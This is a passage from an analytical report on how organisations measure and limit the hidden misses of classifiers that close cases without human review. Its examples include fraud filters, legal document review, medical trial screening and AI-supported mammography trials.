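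The classifier can then advise reviewers, and later act alone on a narrow range of scores. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the approval classifier as a preview on one subscription plan, months before it became the default on several plans. Meta says it will introduce new AI systems for enforcing its rules once they consistently outperform its current methods. Applying that standard to each action separately would be safer, because a system can be better than people on average and still be worse at deciding which accounts to close.

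A limit on actions per hour contains the damage if the classifier fails after passing its tests. In the worst case every action is wrong, so

limit per hour = *L* / (C_FP × *T*),

where *L* is the largest loss the organisation will accept from one fault, C_FP is the cost of each wrong action and *T* is the number of hours it takes to notice. If the bank will accept a loss of 30,000 units and needs four hours to notice, it can allow 25 account closures an hour at a cost of 300 each, or 2,500 holds at a cost of 3 each. With 100,000 payments a day, about 21 an hour would normally score above 96%, so the limit on closures would rarely matter. Without it, a fault that marked every payment could close more than 16,000 accounts in four hours, instead of 100.

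The limit would also stop the software from closing accounts during a real wave of fraud, when the bank most needs it to act. The bank could use the software to hold further payments until a reviewer is free. That is one reason to make the first automatic step reversible and leave closure for later.

Hourly limits are much less effective against slow problems. Inside Retail reports that hackers attacked Instagram over a single weekend. If most of the 20,000 breaches happened then, hackers were using the tool to take over around 400 accounts an hour, and a limit could have prevented many of the breaches. If the breaches were spread evenly over the 44 days in the official filing, there were only about 19 an hour, which could easily be lost among ordinary password resets.

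To catch slower changes, software can monitor how often it acts and send cases back to people when the rate moves outside set limits. The classifier in the running example marks about 2,930 of every 100,000 payments, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than 160. Real payments vary more from day to day, so the bank should set those limits from its own records. A fall to 2,455, as in the example of fraudsters who adapt, should trigger a review just as a rise would. Some faults leave the rate unchanged, so the bank also needs people to check a random sample of decisions.

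Returning cases to people works only if enough reviewers are available and they review well. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, so a user who has just approved a long series of requests may be a poor safeguard. A user who rarely gets requests may pay more attention.

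## Filters that close cases without showing them to anyone

An organisation can keep requests for review rare by using a filter that closes most cases without showing them to anyone. The filter in the running example closes 97,070 of 100,000 payments, including 50 frauds. Reviewers discover the 1,980 false alarms because they open every marked payment, but they never see the 50 frauds that the filter closed.

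### Why the misses stay hidden

Because nothing in the bank's records sets those 50 payments apart, the bank can calculate precision from its ordinary work, but not recall.

This means a filter can get worse while its reported figures improve. Suppose reviewers complain about false alarms, so the bank raises the threshold, and the classifier now marks 800 frauds and 400 honest payments. Precision rises from 32% to 67%, and the reviewers have less than half as much to read. But the classifier now misses 200 frauds instead of 50, so recall falls from 95% to 80%.

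A new kind of fraud might not change the reported figures. If 300 frauds of a kind the classifier doesn't recognise all get low scores, reviewers still see 950 frauds and 1,980 false alarms. Precision stays at 32% while recall falls to 73%.

Recall calculated from the reviewed cases alone will be 100%, because the filter marked every fraud in those records. This can make a better filter look worse. Suppose a new classifier would catch 940 of the 950 frauds that the old one marked and 40 of the 50 it missed. Recall would rise from 95% to 98%, but the bank knows about only the 950, so the new classifier would appear to catch ten fewer frauds.

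### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem that people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. In bail cases, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers can therefore check an algorithm's advice to detain someone the judge released, but not its advice to release someone the judge detained.

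D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a company that made very small loans. Its records showed which borrowers had repaid, but not whether the people its loan officers turned down would have done so. Suppose an AI system would approve 100 applicants whom the officers refused. It would avoid 100 of the officers' mistakes if all of those applicants would have repaid, but make 100 new mistakes if all would have defaulted. The records fit either possibility, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

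Differences between decision-makers can help evaluate an algorithm. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, then have the algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare the results, provided the two judges get similar cases. D'Amour describes a newer method that combines outcomes from both arms of a randomised trial, such as loan officers with and without AI advice, to set tighter limits on how well the AI would do alone. But a filter with a fixed threshold applies the same rule to every case, so no case below the threshold ever gets a label and there is nothing to compare.

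Retraining can make this worse. If the bank retrains its classifier only on reviewed payments, the new version learns nothing from the frauds that the old one closed. If the bank instead counts every closed payment as honest, it will be right 99.95% of the time, but the 50 missed frauds will be labeled honest in the training data. The next version may then close similar payments with even higher confidence.

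According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. These commonly give extra weight to kinds of case that are rare in the sample, which doesn't help when a kind is missing altogether. The bank can fill the gap by sending reviewers a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise close and counting each of those labels 100 times in training.

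### What a random audit can find

The same random sample can serve as an audit. Suppose the bank checks 1,000 of the 97,070 closed payments and scales up the result to estimate the total number of misses:

| Misses in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 97 | 91% |
| 2 | 8% | 194 | 83% |
| 3 or more | Under 2% | 291 or more | 77% or less |

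The estimated number of misses is right on average, but no single audit of this size can produce an estimate equal to the true recall of 95%. The most likely result is a clean sample, with no missed fraud. By the binomial calculation that the bank used to test its scores, a clean sample of 1,000 is still consistent with a miss rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 291 missed frauds and recall as low as 77%.

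For a more convincing audit, the bank would have to check roughly 14,000 of the closed payments. That would give it about a four in five chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 90%. At five minutes each, the checks would take nearly 1,170 hours, almost five times as long as reviewing all the marked payments.

The bank can spread this work out because the sample size it needs depends mainly on how rare the misses are, and much less on how many cases it has closed. If it handles 100,000 payments a day, it could check 1,000 closed payments a day for 16 days and learn about as much, while reading only 1% of the payments it closes. The result would only be an average over the 16 days.

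Wrong labels can distort an audit too. If auditors mistake one honest payment in 1,000 for fraud, the bank will estimate, on average, that it missed about 150 frauds instead of 50.

### Other ways to look for misses

Misses are often concentrated just below the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed frauds are among the 7,070 closed payments with the highest scores, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 90,000. A sample of 1,000 from the first group would contain about six misses, and would almost always contain at least one. The bank could use this sample to judge whether the threshold is too high, but not to learn about frauds that received very low scores.

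In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani suggest sampling decisions at each level of confidence to measure the error rate there. If the bank sampled 800 payments from near the threshold and 200 from the rest, it would probably find four or five misses in the first group. But even if all 200 of the others were honest, there could still be more than 1,300 misses among the 90,000. Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds more misses but gives a weaker guarantee about the rest.

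The bank can also plant known fraudulent payments and count how many the filter marks. If it plants 299 and the filter marks them all, the bank can be 95% confident that recall is at least 99% for frauds like those. That is a much stronger result than a clean audit of 1,000 closed payments, and it is available immediately, so planting cases is a good way to notice that a filter has broken. Planted cases can't reveal a kind of fraud that nobody has thought of planting. They may also be too easy, especially if they are old frauds that the same filter caught. For example, Anthropic's command classifier did better on artificial attacks than on real dangerous actions.

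The bank learns of some missed cases when customers report that money has gone. These reports cost the bank little and don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. But they can take weeks to arrive, and some crimes, such as money laundering, have no victim who would complain.

Finally, a second classifier can search the closed cases. Suppose it catches 80% of frauds, wrongly marks 2% of honest payments, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would mark about 1,980 of the closed payments. Reviewers who read them would find 40 of the 50 missed frauds, compared with about one in a random audit of the same size.

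The overlap between the two classifiers also gives an estimate of the first one's recall. The second classifier catches 800 frauds. If the first caught 760 of those, the bank would estimate its recall at about 95%, which is correct. But if both have the same blind spot, the second might catch only ten of the 50 frauds the first missed. The first would then have caught 790 of the second's 800, and the bank would estimate the first's recall at nearly 99% and conclude that it had missed only 12 frauds.

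### The discard pile in lawsuits

Lawyers have faced this problem on a large scale. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company can have millions to search. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read them from the top, and their decisions keep retraining the software. They stop reading when few relevant documents are turning up, and the rest go unread into a discard pile.

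It is hard for reviewers to judge when they have found enough relevant documents to stop. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) say that most stopping rules for this kind of review have no valid statistical guarantee, and propose rules that do, based on random samples. For example, reviewers could first find 14 relevant documents by random sampling, then read down the ranking until they have reached all 14. The chance that they stop before finding 80% of the relevant documents is less than 5%. Lewis and colleagues also warn against reading far beyond the target, which they found to be a major source of unnecessary cost.

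After the reading stops, lawyers often use an elusion test. They check a random sample of the discard pile, estimate how many relevant documents it contains, and calculate

recall = documents found / (documents found + estimated documents left in the pile).

*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains the appeal of sampling only the discard pile. When relevant documents are rare, a sample of the whole collection has to be very large to contain enough of them. A sample of the discard pile is easier to interpret and may mean less reading.

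But the test assumes that reviewers made no mistakes on the documents they did read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents:

| | Documents | Relevant, estimated from a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test gives a recall of 76% (250,000 of 330,000). With the reviewers' mistakes also counted, recall is 37% (225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents). These hypothetical reviewers are unusually bad, since they reject more than half of the relevant documents they read, but real reviews have shown large gaps too.

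In 2026 the law firm Redgrave had 24 people review 45,004 documents from an archive about opioid sales, using software that learned from their decisions. The elusion test found nothing relevant in the discard pile, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, which put recall at 64%. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that each relevant document a reviewer wrongly rejected also went back into the software as training data. The reviewers' mistakes could therefore train the filter to discard relevant documents, and the elusion test could not detect those mistakes.

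The 64% is uncertain because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The true figure could be anywhere from a little over 50% to about 75%. The expert's judgments are also uncertain. Keeling, who worked on the study, reports in *Results Are In* that the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected but an AI tool had marked as relevant. After seeing the tool's reasons, he changed his mind about ten. Either he had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or the tool's reasons led him to accept some that weren't relevant. The study had no second expert to determine which.

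O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the elusion test with a fuller check during an Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for material on ten topics, once with a leading commercial tool and once with a rival. For the fuller check, an independent reviewer read samples from every part of the collection without knowing the earlier decisions. On five of the six topics where the researchers could compare the two methods, the elusion test put the commercial tool's recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the fuller check did. On the sixth, it put recall 14 points lower.

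On one topic, the barristers found about 13,000 relevant documents with the commercial tool. The elusion test put recall at 94%, which implies about 14,000 relevant documents in total, but the barristers found about 19,000 with the rival tool.

Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had developed the rival tool, and the team wanted to convince the court that it was good enough to use, which is a reason for caution about which tool is better, but less so about the elusion test. O'Halloran and colleagues partly blame reviewers who check their own work and expect to find nothing in the discard pile. Their figures only weakly support this explanation. When an independent reviewer read the same elusion samples, estimated recall fell on three of the ten topics but rose on six.

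The figures show how fragile the test is. On one topic, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% when the independent reviewer took over. In a sample of the typical size, 2,395 documents, disagreement over about 20 of them would be enough to cause that drop.

Courts have started to require broader samples. In an April 2025 ruling on insulin prices, an American judge worried that one company's plan, based on an elusion sample, would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". The judge ordered the company to sample from the whole collection, including documents that reviewers had already accepted or rejected. A court hearing claims against Uber made a similar order, according to an ACEDS article by a consultant who has advised the plaintiffs in both cases.

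Saving effort is a weaker reason to use the elusion test than it seems. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review platform, advises that near the end of a review, sampling the whole collection takes roughly the same effort as sampling only the discard pile. But the platform saves that effort by reusing decisions that reviewers have already made, so sampling the whole collection this way would not catch their mistakes either, unless someone read some of the same documents again.

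### Searching for medical trials

A systematic review of a medical treatment tries to gather every relevant study. Many reviews accept only randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment at random. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* notes that often only about 7% of the records from a standard database search are such trials.

Cochrane, which publishes thousands of systematic reviews, uses a classifier to discard records that are unlikely to be trials. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, trained it on 280,620 records that volunteers had labelled. They chose the threshold on a separate, older set of 49,025 records, aiming for 99% recall because Cochrane's search specialists insisted on it. At that threshold, the classifier discarded 58% of the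 set, and about one in 12 of the records it kept was a trial. In 2018 it saved the volunteers from checking 185,039 of the 449,480 incoming records.

To look for misses, Thomas and colleagues ran the classifier on studies that Cochrane reviews had already included, a large-scale version of planting known cases. It kept 43,783 of 44,007 studies, or 99.5%. The 224 it lost would have affected 178 of the 4,296 reviews, but they did not investigate whether any conclusions would have changed. Most of the lost studies were published before journals expected authors to identify a trial clearly in its title and summary.

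The 99.5% recall excludes records with a very short title or summary, which go to a person because they give the classifier too little information. When the researchers included them, recall fell to 94%.

The test also can't reveal trials that human searchers never found, since it used only studies already in reviews. Selective labels are another risk, because the volunteers' decisions help update the classifier, and apart from the short records, they see only the records it lets through. Checking an occasional random sample of the discarded records would help with both problems.

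Even so, the classifier compares well with the alternatives. Cochrane's standard search terms for finding trials have a recall of about 98.5%, and a keyword search also filters out records without showing them to anyone. People discard relevant studies too. *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening* pooled results from people, software and the two together, and found a false exclusion rate of about 11%, with a range of 4% to 17%.

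Covidence, a company whose software helps researchers carry out reviews, tried to build a broader filter. A language model read each review's criteria and discarded studies that clearly didn't meet them. In development it had 98.6% recall and cut the screening work by an estimated 18%. When a group of users tested it, average recall was still 98%, but in some reviews it was as low as 66%. Recall depended heavily on how the researchers had worded their criteria, and Covidence couldn't predict which reviews would have low recall.

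The company decided not to release the tool and instead offered the Cochrane classifier, for medical and healthcare reviews only. That classifier is used for the same question every time, so its results on past reviews are a much better guide to how it will do on the next one. Users can inspect what it discards and restore a study. Covidence (2026) lets it remove records automatically, while the company's tools for sorting records and extracting data only make suggestions.

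### Cervical smears that nobody read

Laboratories used filters that closed cases without human review long before the current wave of AI. Technicians examine cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most slides have none. In the 1990s, American regulators approved two machines, PAPNET and AutoPap, to recheck slides that a person had already read. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* recounts that regulators then approved AutoPap to screen conventional slides first in 1998, and to do the same for a newer type of slide in 2001. AutoPap could then classify some slides as negative and archive them without manual review.

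Later machines mostly went back to helping a person. AutoPap's successor guided technicians to specific places on a slide. Technicians in the Netherlands have used computer assistance for about 10% to 20% of these slides since July 2023. Under the standard procedure, the software picks out 22 areas of each slide. If all 22 look normal, the technician can skip the rest, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*. A person now sees every slide, but the software still determines which parts nobody will examine. An abnormal cell outside the 22 areas is a hidden miss, as it would be on an archived slide.

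Interest in filtering out whole slides has returned. *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women, reports that specialists confirmed more than 99% of the results the software classified as normal. The paper suggests that software could exclude most of these women without a manual reading. But 99% is not a very demanding standard when disease is rare, just as a 1% error limit was too loose for clearing payments.

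### The case for showing people less

The strict alternative to a filter is to have someone read everything. For 100,000 payments at five minutes each, that would take more than 8,300 hours, while reviewing only the marked payments takes about 244. Even if the bank also checked 14,000 of the closed payments, it would save more than four fifths of the time needed to read them all. Many organisations could never read everything, so without a filter they would leave more cases unread and might choose less well which ones to read.

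A filter might even increase the number of targets that people find. Suppose staff who read every payment would catch 85% of the frauds. With the filter, they see only 950 of the 1,000 frauds, so they have to catch about 89.5% of those to find as many. That is a fairly small improvement, and about one in three of the payments they read is now a fraud, up from one in 100.

People may do better on such a queue. The study of 0.7 million women links specialists' misses to the rarity of abnormal slides. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* reports that computer-assisted screening helps technicians find more abnormalities by reducing their fatigue and giving them more time for difficult cases. Oard and colleagues cite evidence that legal reviewers' judgment of a document depends on whether most of the documents around it are relevant.

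None of this evidence isolates the effect of removing the empty cases. The technicians also had software pointing out suspicious cells, which alone could explain the improvement. A reviewer who gets used to seeing targets may also start to see them where there are none. A better test would compare complete systems with and without the filter and follow up the cases that nobody read, as researchers have begun to do in breast screening.

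## Breast screening with and without a human reading of low-risk scans

Breast screening is an unusually good setting for comparing classifiers that prompt a human reading with filters that replace one. Programmes screen very large numbers of women, keep detailed records, and learn later about many of the cancers they missed. In large studies in Sweden and Germany, a radiologist still read every scan that software rated low-risk. A Spanish trial tested having no one read the low-risk scans.

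### How screening programmes measure errors

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two or three years. Most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists look at each scan. In Norway, each radiologist independently scores the scan from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), according to *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*. If either gives it 2 or more, whether to invite the woman back for further tests is decided at a meeting. Between 2017 and 2021 the Norwegian programme invited back 3.3% of the women it screened and found cancer in 0.62%, so about four in five of those who came back did not have it.

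Programmes call this invitation a recall. The error measure also named recall is unrelated, and screening researchers call it sensitivity. High sensitivity is good, but a high recall rate means more women go through extra scans, biopsies and worry.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Norway had 1.8 per 1,000 screenings. Researchers usually calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the combined number of screen-detected and interval cancers. This counts every interval cancer as a miss, although some were too small to see at the time of the scan or had not started growing. It also leaves out slow-growing cancers that the radiologists overlooked and the next round of screening found.

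### MASAI: one reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

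| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review that includes the trial's detection rates, reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work. That implies an average of about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two. A programme that used to read every scan twice can save at most half of its readings if at least one person still reads each scan.

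The trial's main aim was to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers with AI support, a limit the researchers had set beforehand. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, and allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The difference is based on only 82 cases against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These results are encouraging but are based on even fewer cases.

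The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment did the women no good. A single round of screening can't distinguish between these cases.

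*Augmentation or erosion?* compares screening with and without AI support among the first 80,033 women, and reports false positive results for 1.5% of women in each group. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it.

MASAI removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining readers help from software. Its good results apply to that combination, and a programme that dropped the second reader without adding the software could do much worse. The trial also used only one brand of mammography equipment and one AI system, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

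### PRAIM: a tag and an alert

The German PRAIM study gives a better idea of what radiologists find when they read low-risk scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists could choose to read a scan with software from the company Vara, some of whose staff worked on the study. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the list of cases. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw both outputs and made the decision themselves.

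After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 against 38.4. The adjustment accounted for which radiologists read each scan and whether it had a normal tag, and several checks gave similar results. MASAI's comparison is still more trustworthy because its assignment was random.

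The counts for each kind of output need no such adjustment. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown.

In the AI group, 154,891 women had scans tagged normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of them, and 20 of those recalled had cancer, or about one in 95, compared with one in seven for the AI group as a whole. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal, so reading all of these scans twice would take nearly 3,400 hours, or about 170 hours for each cancer found.

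Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the low-risk scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, instead of 17.6% higher, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read.

But a careful reader might have found more than 20 cancers. In the control group, where neither radiologist reported through the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software rated normal. At that rate, about 36 would have been found among the AI group's normal-rated scans. The gap is near the limit of what chance could produce, and radiologists who saw the normal tag may have relied on it too much. When the study came out, the researchers did not yet know how many interval cancers would follow.

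### Córdoba: low-risk scans that nobody reads

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study that used old scans to simulate a "no radiologist" stream, which left the scans of women with low scores unread. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested such a stream on 31,301 women as they came for routine screening in Córdoba, Spain.

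The trial applied two strategies to every woman's scan. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara first scored the scan. Scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read those that scored 8 to 10. The trial used the same version of the software as MASAI, where a radiologist still read scans that scored 7.

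The AI strategy left 19,917 scans unread and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports which strategy found each of the 252 cancers:

| | AI strategy found | AI strategy missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reading found | 174 | 24 | 198 |
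| Standard reading missed | 54 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 228 | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in scans that the software had ruled out, and 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with AI support and passed as normal. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

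However, this advantage came from the help that the software gave radiologists with the remaining scans, since leaving scans unread can't find a cancer. A programme could keep that help and also have people read the low-risk scans. If they found all 11 cancers that the filter cleared, the total would rise from 228 to 239. Compared with that programme, the filter missed 4.6% of the cancers and saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed. The true loss might be smaller, because in 10 of the 11 cases only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything.

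The AI strategy did worse on recalls. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%, while the researchers had set a limit of 5%. Even allowing for chance, the increase was at least 9%, so the strategy exceeded the limit. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. The AI strategy recalled around 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. It recalled nobody from the unread group, so all of the extra recalls came from scans that radiologists read with AI support.

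Results also differed by type of scan. Some women had ordinary digital mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices. The AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women per 1,000 screened with ordinary mammograms, but both rates stayed about the same with tomosynthesis. Nine of the 11 cancers that the filter cleared were in tomosynthesis scans, although these made up less than half of all scans. The software may be less accurate on these scans, or radiologists may be better at spotting a subtle cancer in slices than in a flat image.

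The researchers could count these 11 cancers only because two radiologists had read every scan under the standard strategy. In a clinic that relied on the filter, the 11 women would have received normal results. Some would probably have found a lump months later, and others would have waited for their next screening. The clinic could look up the scores of women who later developed cancer, but a radiologist would have to re-examine each old scan to judge whether the tumour had been visible. A random audit of the unread scans would have to be very large, since only about one in 1,800 contained such a cancer.

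The paired design can't compare interval cancer rates between the two strategies, because each woman was screened with both. If standard reading found a cancer that the filter had cleared, doctors could treat it before it became an interval cancer. MASAI could compare the rates because different women received each kind of screening. To measure the harm from unread scans in the same way, a trial would have to randomly assign some women to a programme that leaves low-risk scans unread, then wait two years.

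### A million Norwegian scans

Past scans can supply much larger numbers. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's software on 1,017,208 scans from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had already read each one, and the researchers knew which women had cancer found at screening or in the following two years. They calculated how many of these cancers the software would have ruled out at different thresholds:

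| Share of scans ruled out | Screen-detected cancers ruled out | Interval cancers ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

Ruling out 70% of scans would have cleared 625 women who went on to have an interval cancer. Two radiologists had already read those women's scans and the programme had not diagnosed cancer in any of them, so leaving the scans unread would not have changed that result. The only additional missed cancers would have been the 107 that radiologists found among the ruled-out scans, which would have lowered the programme's sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%.

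Many of the 625 cancers were probably invisible at the time of the scan. About 19% of the invasive ones with known subtypes were triple-negative, a type that tends to grow quickly, compared with 7% of the interval cancers whose scans had scored in the top 3%. This fits tumours that appeared or grew rapidly after screening. Some of the 625 may still have been visible and overlooked by everyone, so the figure doesn't show how many were preventable misses.

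The 107 cases are a better measure of the harm the filter would do. In 12 of them, both radiologists had independently given the scan a score of 3 or more, meaning they found it suspicious, but the filter would have cleared the woman.

The rate of cancers that radiologists would have found also rises steeply as more scans go unread. In the lowest-scoring half, radiologists found one cancer for about every 24,000 scans. Between the 50% and 70% thresholds they found one for every 2,400, and between 80% and 90% one for every 460. An average over all scans below the threshold hides this rise, so a programme choosing how many scans to leave unread should look at the cancer rate in the last group it would add.

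A filter might make up for the cancers it misses if radiologists used the time saved to look more closely at suspicious scans. The 3% of scans that the software scored as most suspicious included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had scored the scan as normal in 226 of these cases. Radiologists would have had to catch 107 of the 344, just under a third, to offset the cancers lost by ruling out 70% of scans. That may be possible, but the software gave one score for the whole examination, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reacted to the tumour. They also had to assume that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before.

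The three studies of low-risk scans agree fairly well on ordinary mammograms:

| Low-risk scans | Number | Cancers that radiologists found | Per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lowest 70% | About 712,000 | 107 | 1.5 |
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, control group | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Córdoba, ordinary mammograms | About 10,800 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Córdoba, tomosynthesis | About 9,100 | 9 | 9.8 |

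The Córdoba figures are uncertain because the counts are small, and the studies used different software and thresholds. But for ordinary mammograms, radiologists seem to find around two cancers per 10,000 low-risk scans, compared with about 60 per 10,000 scans overall. The evidence for leaving tomosynthesis scans unread is much weaker. Newer software may give different results. A later version of Transpara gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in a set of Norwegian scans, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI and Córdoba.

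### What regulators and screening programmes allow

British rules currently prevent screening programmes from copying the Córdoba design. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in September 2024, allows software to support the evaluation of an X-ray but says it "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle what the regulations mean. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* likewise says that in England only trained human operators can be responsible for evaluating a scan.

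These regulations cover ionising radiation, so they apply to X-rays but not to ordinary photographs. That helps explain why the health service can let DERM discharge a patient whose skin lesion no specialist has seen, while a person must still read every mammogram. The difference comes from how the images are made and has little to do with the software's error rate or the harm a missed cancer does.

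A British trial called EDITH will keep within the rules by having at least one person look at every image. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a register of clinical trials, the researchers plan to include 660,000 women and start enrolling them in May 2026. They will compare standard double reading with two alternatives. In one, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, as in MASAI, AI sends low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk scans to two. The trial allows at most two extra recalls per 1,000 women, while the Córdoba strategy added about seven. The first analysis will come before the interval cancer results, which will take more than three years.

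In the United States and the European Union, makers of medical software need permission for each intended use. ScreenPoint Medical's American clearance and European certificate cover Transpara as an aid for doctors who read the scans themselves. The company acknowledges that neither covers using it to rule out scans without a human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Córdoba researchers also consider the legal position unsettled and called for more work on the law and safety of unread scans.

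Professional advice is similarly cautious. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations treat AI as an optional aid that radiologists can always overrule (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*). The society thinks AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, provided programmes monitor the results closely. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, which ran MASAI.

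The British rules could change. On 10 September 2026, a national commission published recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare, including faster access to effective AI and continuous monitoring of its performance in use, according to the government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also found that public support depended on human oversight, among other safeguards, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. When the college responded, the government and the medicines regulator had not yet decided which recommendations to adopt.

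## How well people review what a classifier flags

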